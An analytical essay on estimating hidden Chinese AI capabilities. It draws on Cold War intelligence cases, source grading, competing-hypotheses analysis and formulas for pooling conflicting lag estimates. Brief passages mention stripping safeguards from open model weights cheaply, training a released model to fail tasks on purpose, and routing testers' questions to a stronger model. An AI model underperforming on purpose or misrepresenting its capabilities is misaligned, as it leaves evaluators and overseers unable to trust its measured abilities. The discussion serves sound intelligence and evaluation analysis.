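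Chinese spies may have known more than the public record contained. In September, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He also warned that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

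None of the risks that Martin describes from Chen's article concerns code-breaking, but this is almost no evidence of what Chen's ministry knew. A minister would have left the discoveries out of a public journal whether he had learned of them from a spy or had never heard of them. The article is better evidence that senior officials took the announced models seriously. Two of The Straits Times' sources also described Chinese authorities as deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

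Outsiders may get fewer clues about unreleased American models in future. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

### What silence is worth after a search

Until December, an observer searching the public record would have found no announcement of an American breakthrough in code-breaking. How much a failed search like this should lower an estimate depends on how likely it was to find a breakthrough if there was one.

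Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a secret AI project of some particular kind. A search would have a 50% chance of finding it, would never mistake something else for it, and finds nothing. Out of 100 such situations, the project exists in 20, and the search misses it in 10 of those. It also finds nothing in the 80 where there is no project. The project therefore exists in 10 of the 90 situations in which the search finds nothing, or about 11%. With p for the prior probability and d for the chance of detection, the general formula is:

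P(project | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The estimate would fall from 20% to 18% if the search had a 10% chance of finding the project, and to about 2% if it had a 90% chance.

Repeating a search helps only if the new search could find what the last one missed. If a second, independent search had a 50% chance of detecting the project and found nothing, the estimate would fall from 11% to about 6%. But searching the same satellite pictures again for an underground project should leave the estimate at 11%.

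The chance of detection also depends on the kind of project. Suppose the 20% consists of a 5% chance of a large project, which the search would find 80% of the time, and a 15% chance of a small one, which it would find 20% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a large project falls to about 1%, but the probability of a small one falls only to about 13%. Readers told only that the search "found no secret project" would not learn of this difference.

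### Is there a large secret Chinese project?

Nobody has published good evidence of a large, secret Chinese project to train models that surpass the country's public ones. The case that one exists rests mainly on motive and opportunity. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. Officials have discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, which would discourage employees from talking.

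ChinaTalk imagines several futures for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and the rest of the world hears only rumours. In another, officials keep evaluating it because nobody wants the blame if its release goes wrong. The scenarios are invented, but the incentive to avoid blame is familiar and could cause a long delay that nobody planned.

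The events of August are some evidence against both. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview on one important test of hacking, and Z.ai delayed the release of its weights by two weeks. If Beijing had already decided to withhold models at that level, it would probably have stopped the release. It may still withhold a stronger model.

A large project would also need a lot of chips. One with 200,000 H100e would have about two and a half times the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. By the earlier rough estimates, China uses between 0.4 and 1.8 million H100e for training, so the project would take between 11% and 50% of that. If each halving of computing power sets progress back about 3.25 months, the public models would fall behind by about two weeks if the project took 11%, and by more than three months if it took 50%. Outsiders would not notice a two-week delay, and although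 they might notice a three-month one, a shortage of chips would look the same.

Even then, the project would have less than a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2, a single American data centre. To get ahead of the American frontier, it would need much better methods than anyone else's, and it would have to develop them while China's public developers were short of chips. In January 2026 Chinese AI executives said that limited computing power was forcing them to concentrate on current projects, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The executives had an interest in complaining about this, but the chip counts support their claim of a shortage.

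Spreading the project out would make it harder to see from above. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to carry out a large training run together. But a project with 200,000 H100s would need 40 such sites, each with its own builders, technicians and suppliers. If each site had a 2% chance of being exposed, independently of the others, there would be a 55% chance that at least one would be exposed.

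The project would also need skilled people, and moving them from public companies would be hard to hide. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If even a few dozen senior researchers left a company that small and stopped publishing, former colleagues would probably notice. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to a study Qian cites. But China's domestic pool is growing, because more of the top researchers who studied there now stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours.

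Suppliers may also hold evidence of a secret project. Qian reports that Chinese companies still buy specialised training data, and the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found that American firms provide some of it. A secret project that used such data, rented chips abroad or copied American models through distillation would leave records with foreign companies. It could avoid all three, but it would then lose much of what has kept China's public models close to the frontier.

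Together, these arguments make it unlikely that China has a secret project ahead of the best American models. Its companies much more likely have ordinary unreleased models that are a few months ahead of their public ones, and the release-delay correction estimates that gap.

A small state project that adapts a public model is also quite likely. According to Martin, leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, which might also help to train AI for such attacks. A Chinese agency could download GLM-5.3 and train it further on records of its own hacking operations. The House committees say that removing the safeguards from the model's weights takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Such a project would need few chips and few people, so the fact that nobody has found one should hardly lower the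 estimated probability that one exists.

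## Checking for deliberate deception

An adversary may hide evidence so well that a search finds nothing, or plant false evidence for the search to find. In 1957 American intelligence agencies examined how far the Soviet Union could be misleading them. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) distinguishes concealment, which keeps an observer from learning the truth, from deception, which leads the observer to believe something false.

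Analysts should respond differently to denial, exaggeration and a planted false picture. In a case of denial, such as a company's silence about its best model, the analyst should widen the range around the estimate. Exaggeration starts from something real, as when a developer publishes only its best score, so the analyst can keep the evidence but discount it. A planted false picture has little or nothing real behind it, so an analyst who discovers one has to discard it and doubt everything else that came through the same channels.

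A deceiver may want the estimate to be too high or too low. According to the CIA, a hoax that convinced nobody could still succeed in a crisis if it kept analysts from reaching a firm answer in time.

### The Moscow air display of 1955

In the usual story of the "bomber gap", Soviet pilots at an air show in July 1955 flew the same few bombers past the stand repeatedly, and American observers counted every pass as new aircraft. Accounts differ on the details. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history that cites a book by Lawrence Freedman, describes ten Bison jets that looked like at least 20. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012), ten bombers, a mix of Bison jets and Bear turboprops, made six passes and observers counted 60.

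Records from 1955 fit neither version. The alarm began in April, when observers at rehearsals for the May Day parade saw as many as ten Bisons flying in formation, according to the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council. Five aircraft could not have produced that formation. The US Air Force inferred that at least 17 existed. By 5 May, photographs had confirmed at least 13, according to CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955).

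The July show then included 12 Bisons and 7 Bears, no more than in the rehearsals, as CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1955) reported the next day. The bulletin doesn't mention repeated passes. The pilots may still have circled, but if they did, it didn't raise the official count. The later history is also unreliable on other details. It describes Bisons at a 1955 May Day air display that rain had cancelled.

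The serious error was in the forecasts.

| Forecast made | For | Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 1955 | Mid-1957 | 50 (Bisons only) |
| April 1955, by the Air Force | End of 1957 | 247 (Bisons only) |
| August 1956 | Mid-1957 | About 220 |
| August 1956 | Mid-1960 | About 800 |
| 1957 | 1960 | 400–600, including tankers |
| 1958 | 1960 | 100–200, including tankers |

The last two rows come from a comparison by the president's son in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. By May 1957 the CIA thought Soviet units had only 65 to 85 heavy bombers, about a third of the number forecast (CIA, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, 1957). The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service as bombers.

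According to *Metz, France*, the agencies repeated the forecast of 800 bombers in January 1957, although U-2 spy planes had photographed nine bomber bases the previous July and found no Bisons at any of them. They could repeat it because it relied mainly on the argument that the Soviet Union needed to be able to strike America and would have to use bombers for some years, so it would build them. The Soviet Union instead put its effort into missiles.

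The 1957 study considered whether the whole bomber programme was a show to mislead Americans about Soviet strength in 1960. It judged this unlikely but could not disprove it. It also noted that the Soviets had passed up easy ways to raise the estimate of their current strength. If Moscow did intend to deceive, Americans were misled mostly by their own assumptions.

### The invented army of 1944

The Allies created a far more complete false picture before the Normandy landings. In Operation Fortitude, they tried to persuade Germany that the main attack would come near Calais and that they also threatened Norway. They invented an army group in south-east England, under General George Patton, and gave it radio traffic and dummy landing craft.

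Most of the detail reached Berlin from German spies whom British intelligence controlled. The best known, Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, had a network of more than two dozen fictitious agents. Three days after the landings, he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. By then, German intelligence had overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain by at least half, and German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

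The Germans had several channels that agreed with each other, but the British controlled all the agents, and Allied fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft away. The Allies were also reading German ciphers, so they could see which parts of the story Berlin believed. The CIA later noted that deceivers often depend on this kind of feedback, which is a good reason for an intelligence agency to keep its conclusions secret.

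Fortitude also fit what the Germans already believed. They expected a landing near Calais because the Channel crossing is shortest there. Historians still disagree about how much the deception strengthened that belief.

### When the adversary may control the source

In the earlier illustration, an engineer reported a secret hacking model, and one overall figure included the risk that the story was planted. Separating out that risk shows how much damage a planted story can do. Suppose a source the adversary does not control would send the report with probability 0.6 if the model exists and 0.1 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is still 6, so the report raises the estimated probability that the model exists from 20% to 60%.

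Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the adversary controls the source and would send the report either way. The report arrives if the source is controlled, or if it is not controlled and sends the report anyway:

if the model exists: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

if it does not: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95, and the report raises the estimate only to about 33%.

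More detail from the same source can't solve this problem. If there is a chance c that the adversary controls the source, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/c, even for a report that an uncontrolled source would always send if the report were true and never send if it were false. With c at 30%, the limit is about 3.3, and no report from that source could raise a 20% estimate above about 45%.

The report should also make the analyst more suspicious of the source. A controlled source would always send it, while an uncontrolled one would send it only 20% of the time overall, so receiving it raises the probability that the source is controlled from 30% to about 68%.

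These figures assume that the adversary would send the report whether or not it was true. If the adversary would plant it only when the model did not exist, the ratio would be 0.42/0.37, or about 1.1, and the report would be almost worthless as evidence.

### Checks on a suspicious report

To estimate the chance of control, the analyst can start with motive, opportunity and means. The adversary must gain something if the analyst believes the report, be able to reach the channel, and be able to produce convincing material. A motive alone is weak evidence, since nearly every source has one.

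The source's history matters too, but a long record of accurate reports can be part of the deception. The CIA described how a service builds up a controlled agent by slowly improving his information and giving him plausible stories about how he gets it. Early on D-Day, British intelligence had the double agent Garbo warn the Germans of the landings, too late for the warning to help them. Past reports are reassuring only if they revealed something the adversary would have badly wanted to keep secret.

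Agreement between channels helps only if one adversary couldn't control them all. Suppose two channels each carry the report above. If each has a separate 30% chance of being controlled, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.95 × 1.95, or about 3.8, and the estimate rises from 20% to 49%. If there is instead a 30% chance that the adversary controls both, the calculation is:

(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6²) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1²) = 0.552/0.307 ≈ 1.8

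The estimate then rises to only 31%, slightly less than after one report. Honest but imperfect sources often fail to report the same thing, so agreement between two sources is also a sign that someone may be controlling both.

Finally, the analyst can ask how hard the evidence would be to fake. In 1957 the agencies set aside the evidence that could not be a hoax, assumed that the rest was one, and compared the effort needed to produce it with what Moscow would gain. They concluded that faking the evidence of the Soviet system for directing fighters would be at least as hard as building the system. The missile sites around Moscow also involved far more construction than a hoax seemed to need. But a country with a real programme can still exaggerate it, and the agencies could not tell whether Moscow had built more sites than it had missiles for.

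### Grading the source and the report

Many intelligence and police services summarise such judgements with the Admiralty system, which the Royal Navy developed around the start of the Second World War. They use a letter to describe the source and a number to describe the information.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
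| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Analysts are meant to grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information, since a good source can pass on a false rumour and a liar can tell the truth. In practice people tend to merge the two judgements. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (1968), by Baker, McKendry and Mace, found that most grades in a US Army exercise were matching pairs such as B2 and C3, where the letter rates the source and the number rates the information. Michael Samet asked army officers in 1975 what probabilities the grades implied, and their answers varied widely.

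The scales have other faults. F and 6 mean that the analyst doesn't know, but their position at the bottom makes them look like the worst grades. "Confirmed" does not require the other sources to be independent, so the several reports from Curveball could have seemed to confirm one another. A single letter covers both a source's honesty and their access, although an honest engineer may know nothing about the project.

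The system is weakest against deliberate deception, because an adversary can manufacture the kind of record that earns a source a high grade. Garbo, for example, was a British double agent whose German handlers trusted him completely. An analyst could add a separate probability that the adversary controls the source and use it as in the calculation above.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) sets it out in eight steps. The analyst lists several hypotheses and the evidence, then marks in a table whether each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst then tries to reject hypotheses, favoring the one with the least evidence against it, and checks how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. The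 remaining steps include reporting the alternatives and naming future events that would change the conclusion.

Suppose a leaked company memo describes an unreleased Chinese model that can break into defended networks. The model may be real, the company may be boasting, or the Chinese government may have planted the memo.

| Evidence | Real | Boast | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's technical details are correct | Fits | Fits | Fits |
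| The company's newest released model stalls early in simulated attacks | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| The company hasn't mentioned the model to investors it is courting | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| The company has been buying simulated networks for training | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Two former employees separately describe the model | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |

The technical details may have impressed the analyst most, but they fit every hypothesis and so don't help to choose between them. "Real" conflicts with one row of evidence and the other two hypotheses conflict with two each, but this difference depends on the former employees. If they turn out to have heard the story from the same person, the analyst should drop their row, and the three hypotheses tie.

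Counting conflicts is a crude way to weigh evidence. A poor released model is only mildly surprising if the company is holding back a better one, while two independent witnesses would be hard to explain if the model did not exist. The table counts each as one conflict. It also leaves out prior odds, so it would produce the same result whether such memos were usually true or almost always false.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the method in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They compared analysts who had just been trained in it with others from the same cohort who could work as they liked. The analysts judged which of several fictional tribes a person belonged to, using statistics about each tribe that let the researchers calculate the correct probabilities. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were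 slightly less accurate and less consistent.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not, and coded their written notes to study how they reached their answers. Those who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. Evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and it may have increased inconsistency and error.

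The two papers probably describe the same 50 people, so they should count as roughly one experiment. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also supplied the hypotheses and honest evidence, whereas an analyst facing deception first has to think of that possibility. The method may still be useful for listing explanations and finding the evidence that separates them, but these results don't support using its tally as an estimate.

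### When suspicion explains everything

In the example, an analyst who strongly suspected a plant could remove both conflicts from that column by supposing that Beijing coached the former employees and bought the simulated networks as props. "Plant" would then have no conflicts and would rank first. Heuer's method favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, so a theory of deception that can explain away any evidence has an unfair advantage.

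The CIA made this mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who first contacted the agency in 1962 and defected in 1964. He said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, and James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn. The CIA had real grounds for suspicion, because Nosenko had lied about his rank and parts of his story were inconsistent. It imprisoned him for more than three years without trial, much of that time in a specially built cell.

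Nosenko had also given the Americans valuable information, some of which helped them find microphones hidden in their Moscow embassy. Those who thought he was a plant argued that the KGB had given up these secrets to make him believable, so they counted his accurate information against him as well as his mistakes.

Suppose a genuine defector would provide valuable leads 80% of the time and a planted one 20% of the time. Good leads then have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a genuine defector. Someone may insist that a plant would provide good leads just as often, which reduces the ratio to 1. But a lack of good leads would then also have a ratio of 1, so neither outcome would be evidence that the defector was planted.

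The CIA cleared Nosenko in the late 1960s and later employed him as a consultant, although Tennent Bagley, one of his former handlers, always maintained that Nosenko was a plant. In a 1987 article on the case, Heuer compared several ways of judging a defector. One was to ask whether the KGB would have sacrificed so much to establish him. Another was to make predictions from each theory and see which came true.

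The CIA rightly wrote in 1957 that failing to rule out deception is no reason to presume it. An analyst who suspects deception should write down in advance what evidence would lower that suspicion.

### Which AI evidence is cheap to fake?

Leaked memos, screenshots of test scores and anonymous posts are easy to fake. A company could also easily manipulate tests of its online service by passing testers' questions to a stronger model, including another company's.

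A developer would find it very hard to inflate a downloaded model's score on a held-out test, but could train the model to fail at certain tasks or release a weakened version. Such tests therefore protect an analyst far better against exaggerated capabilities than against hidden ones.

Data centres fall between the two extremes. An empty building would soon look suspicious to anyone watching its cooling equipment, so a convincing decoy would have to produce heat. Running heaters at 100 megawatts for a year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $70 million, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A government could afford that, but it would need a good reason to spend the money, and the builders and the power company would have to keep the secret.

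Claims about withheld models are the easiest to plant. The best evidence for such a claim is a new result that others can verify, such as the cryptographic attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026. Chinese experts could check the mathematics, but they had to rely on Anthropic's account of how much of the work the model had done.

AI also makes false documents easier to produce. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, warns that an informant could run a model on his own computer, train it on his past reports and generate new ones in the same style. Fabricators used to need an intelligence service's help to make convincing photographs and documents. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science also warned in 2023 that China's rivals could use AI to make fake technical documents, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*.

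Suppose a genuine document about a secret project would leak 20% of the time if the project existed, and a forged one would appear 2% of the time whether or not the project existed. Seeing such a document would then have a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favor of the project existing. If easier forgery raises the 2% to 20%, the ratio falls to 1.8. Genuine leaks therefore become weaker evidence, which helps any government that wants to deny one.

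Correct terminology and extensive detail used to be some evidence that a document was genuine, but AI can now produce both. The analyst should look instead for claims that can be checked against other sources. If a memo says that a company added cooling equipment to a particular building in March, satellite photographs can confirm or refute it. A forger could copy that fact from public photographs, so a correct prediction about something not yet visible is better evidence.

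Mulligan thinks that human sources will become more valuable as fakes multiply, and imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every important real one. An eavesdropper who picked a call at random would have a 9% chance of getting a real one. If an informant could recognise 90% of the real calls and mistook only 10% of the fakes for real, 47% of the calls he approved would be real. Mulligan is a former CIA case officer, so he has some reason to favour human sources, but the reasoning is sound unless the informant is dishonest, since one controlled by the adversary will approve the fakes.

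## Combining estimates that conflict

Credible estimates may still disagree after an analyst has checked every source for bias and deception. In 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese AI models lagged behind American ones ranged from two to ten months. Before combining conflicting estimates, the analyst should check whether they measure the same thing.

### Lining up the published lags

The often-quoted seven-month gap is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months over that period, so the average doesn't measure the gap in 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) also uses Epoch AI's index, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones and covers only January to May 2026.

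*How far behind are open models* gives the details behind Håvard Tveit Ihle's separate figures for public and private tests. It uses 17 tests and sets thresholds on each, usually every five percentage points. The lag is the time from when the first closed model passes a threshold to when the first open model does.

| Lag in months | Estimate by | What it compares | Period | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
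| 2 | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | Those DeepSeek reported |
| 3–6 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | Standard reasoning tests |
| 4 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI's index |
| 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models | 2026 | Nine public tests |
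| 4–7 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | April–June 2026 | Short tasks and simulated networks |
| About 7 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Average since 2023 | Epoch AI's index |
| 8 | CAISI | V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | Nine public and private tests |
| 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed models | 2026 | Eight private tests |

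The top two rows are different readings of the same company's results. DeepSeek's paper, which Willison quotes, put V4 ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 came out four to five months after the models it beat and about two months after the ones it trailed. DeepSeek's own reading was less favorable than CAISI's.

Whether an estimate covers Chinese models or open-weight ones makes little difference. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis using only Chinese open models and got almost the same results from mid-2024 onwards. The choice of skill matters more, so two estimates that seem to conflict could both be right. For example, UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, while Ihle's analysis found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025.

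Analysts also differ in what they count as catching up. Epoch AI (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. The American frontier reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and stayed near that level until Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. K2.6's lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, the model it matched, but five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when American models moved past K2.6's level.

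CAISI's eight-month estimate and Epoch AI's four-month estimate are closer than they look, because CAISI and Epoch AI measured the gap differently. When CAISI matched V4 with GPT-5, it counted from GPT-5's release. For Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson counted from the day the frontier advanced past the matched model. They also treated an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher would have raised their estimate from four months to six. Definitions can't explain the whole difference, though, because CAISI's trend lines for the two countries also ran about eight months apart.

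Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the tests. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, a few tests, including the private PortBench, have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower the models' scores. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath, another private test, which may have raised OpenAI's scores. Both problems would exaggerate the lag measured on private tests. But Ihle's analysis suggests that the lag on real work is even longer than private tests show, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that tests contain.

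Some figures don't belong in the comparison. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding. The 3% is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one test, and nobody can convert it into months without knowing how quickly scores on that test were rising.

When the estimates are compared on the same question, the evidence supports a lag in general ability of about seven months in mid-2026, and probably between five and nine. For unfamiliar tasks, the lag is probably closer to nine. The estimate may already be out of date. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index at the start of September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best Chinese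 model was 18 points behind by November. Better American models explain part of the difference, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies disagreed much more widely about Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the agencies thought the country could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". In June 1961 the agencies' joint estimate gave the CIA director's view that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers in operation. In dissenting footnotes, the Air Force put the number at 120, while the Army and Navy put it at no more than a few.

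The Air Force, CIA, Army and Navy had all seen the same spy-plane photographs and recordings of missile tests. The Air Force assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a decisive advantage and would build missiles as fast as they could. The CIA expected a steadier programme, since the tests had gone well. The Army and Navy gave more weight to the lack of confirmed launch sites away from the test range. Each service's view also suited its budget interests, because the Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for funding.

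That summer, analysts searched satellite photographs of Soviet railways for launch sites, because the first Soviet intercontinental missile was so large that it had to travel by rail. The photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate in September to between 10 and 25 launchers. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had also reported that the force was small. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50. The true number was about four, because the missile was expensive and slow to fuel and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one.

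If "a few" means five, averaging the three positions in June would have given 67, more than ten times the true number. The useful step was to photograph something that would look different depending on who was right, in this case the land beside the railways.

### Team A and Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside critics write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic forces from the same secret evidence the agencies' analysts used. The analysts became known as Team A and the critics as Team B. Two of Team B's three panels studied technical questions. The third and best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. It accused the agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, and concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war.

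Many of Team B's specific claims proved wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235, according to Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed such a system anyway, so failing to find one could not count against the theory.

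Team A also did badly. A 1989 CIA review found that estimates made between 1974 and 1986 had consistently overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Pipes continued to defend Team B's view of Soviet aims. Warsaw Pact plans revealed after the Cold War do show preparations for using nuclear weapons early in a war, but they don't show that the Soviet Union expected to win a nuclear war.

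In 1978, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the choice of critics for Pipes's panel because they represented only one side of the debate. A second team whose members already agree with each other adds roughly one new opinion, however large it is.

Averaging two estimates cancels error only when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose one estimate puts a lag at four months and another at eight. If the true lag is seven months, the estimates are off by three months and one month, an average of two, while their mean of six is off by only one. If the true lag is ten months, the estimates are off by six and two, an average of four, and their mean is also off by four. Averaging the two teams' estimates of the pace of Soviet modernisation would not have cancelled any error, because both were too high.

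### Formulas for pooling

Pooling means combining several probability judgements into one. Suppose three analysts estimate the probability that a Chinese company has an unreleased model that can break into a defended network unaided, and their estimates are 60%, 70% and 80%. The simplest method is to take the mean, 70%.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The analyst converts each probability into odds, multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

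pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Here the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The cube root of their product, 14, is about 2.41, which is a probability of 71%. The two methods differ more when one analyst is very confident. For answers of 50%, 50% and 99.9%, the mean is 67% and the geometric method gives 91%. The geometric result is an improvement only if the confident analyst has good reason to be so sure.

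Neither formula takes account of what evidence the analysts used. Suppose all three started from a 20% prior, or odds of 0.25, and then each saw different and independent evidence. Dividing each analyst's odds by 0.25 gives the likelihood ratio of that analyst's evidence, which is 6, 9.33 or 16. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by all three:

0.25 × 6 × 9.33 × 16 ≈ 224

Odds of 224 to 1 equal a probability of 99.6%, which is higher than any of the three answers because each analyst had only a third of the evidence.

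Now suppose all three read only the same report. They share one piece of evidence and differ only in how much they trust it, so the pooled answer should stay at about 70%.

Most real cases fall in between. If the analysts all read one report that raised the probability from 20% to 50%, and each then found separate evidence, the shared report should count only once. It brings the odds to 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratios of the separate evidence, which are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, gives combined odds of about 14 to 1, or 93%.

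The relationship between the sources changed the answer by almost 30 percentage points, compared with one point for the choice between the two averages, so an analyst with limited time should spend it finding out where the estimates came from.

The prior also matters. If the three analysts had started from 90% and seen independent evidence, their answers of 60%, 70% and 80% would mean that each had found a reason for doubt, and the combined probability would be only about 15%.

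### Tracing estimates to their sources

The analyst traces each estimate through its citations to whoever ran the test or saw the event, and notes what that person measured and when. The analyst then groups estimates that have the same origin and counts each group once. The published lags fall into four main groups.

| Origin | Figures that depend on it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | CAISI's 2 months; DeepSeek's 3–6 months |
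| Scores collected by Epoch AI | Its 7-month average; Edwards and Emberson's 4 months; most of *How far behind are open models* |
| CAISI's tests | 8 months for V4 |
| UK AISI's tests | 4–7 months for hacking |

Three articles repeat these figures without adding a new measurement, which can make the figures look better supported than they are. The Cipher Brief attributed a lag of three to six months to "some assessments" and added that DeepSeek acknowledged it, which reads like two sources. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* repeated DeepSeek's figure, though its writers thought the gap felt larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called DeepSeek's figure broadly consistent with a lead of about seven months.

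ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China's lag at six to seven months. It starts from Epoch AI's average, so an analyst who counted both estimates would count Epoch AI's twice. The article's own contribution is a personal estimate that unreleased models add two months to the American lead.

Figures also change as people repeat them. Barry's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 came from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but the November article in Tom's Hardware described it as a gap in "intelligence". The same article gave the lag estimated by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, as three to six months, although Tom's Hardware had reported it as 4.4 months in September. The November article's headline figure of nine months was a projection of what the lag might be if distillation became harder.

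Sometimes the analyst can't tell where an estimate came from. Axios reported David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months without saying how he reached it. He may have had access to classified evidence, or he may have relied on Epoch AI's work. Until the analyst knows which, Sacks's figure should add very little to the combined estimate.

Separate tests can also share errors. CAISI and Epoch AI both use a method based on item response theory and include the science test GPQA-Diamond. According to Interconnects, both run models with simple, standard tools instead of the coding software that developers train them to use. If that puts Chinese models at an unfair disadvantage, both institutions will overstate how far those models lag.

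A rough formula shows how much shared errors matter. If n estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then together they are worth:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent estimates

With a correlation of 0.5, the eight figures in the first table would be equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates. Even a hundred estimates with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

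The estimate for GLM-5.2 is better corroborated, because CAISI and UK AISI used different questions and both found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Their agreement is stronger evidence than several articles quoting the same index. But their joint test of Kimi K3 counts as one result, even though CAISI published it in both institutes' names.

### Weights and extremes

An analyst can give more weight to sources with better records. If the person who said 80% gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the mean rises from 70% to 72.5%. Short records are a poor basis for even this small change. If two analysts are each right 70% of the time, there is a 46% chance that after ten questions each, one will have at least two more right answers than the other. Equal weights are a sensible default until the records are much longer.

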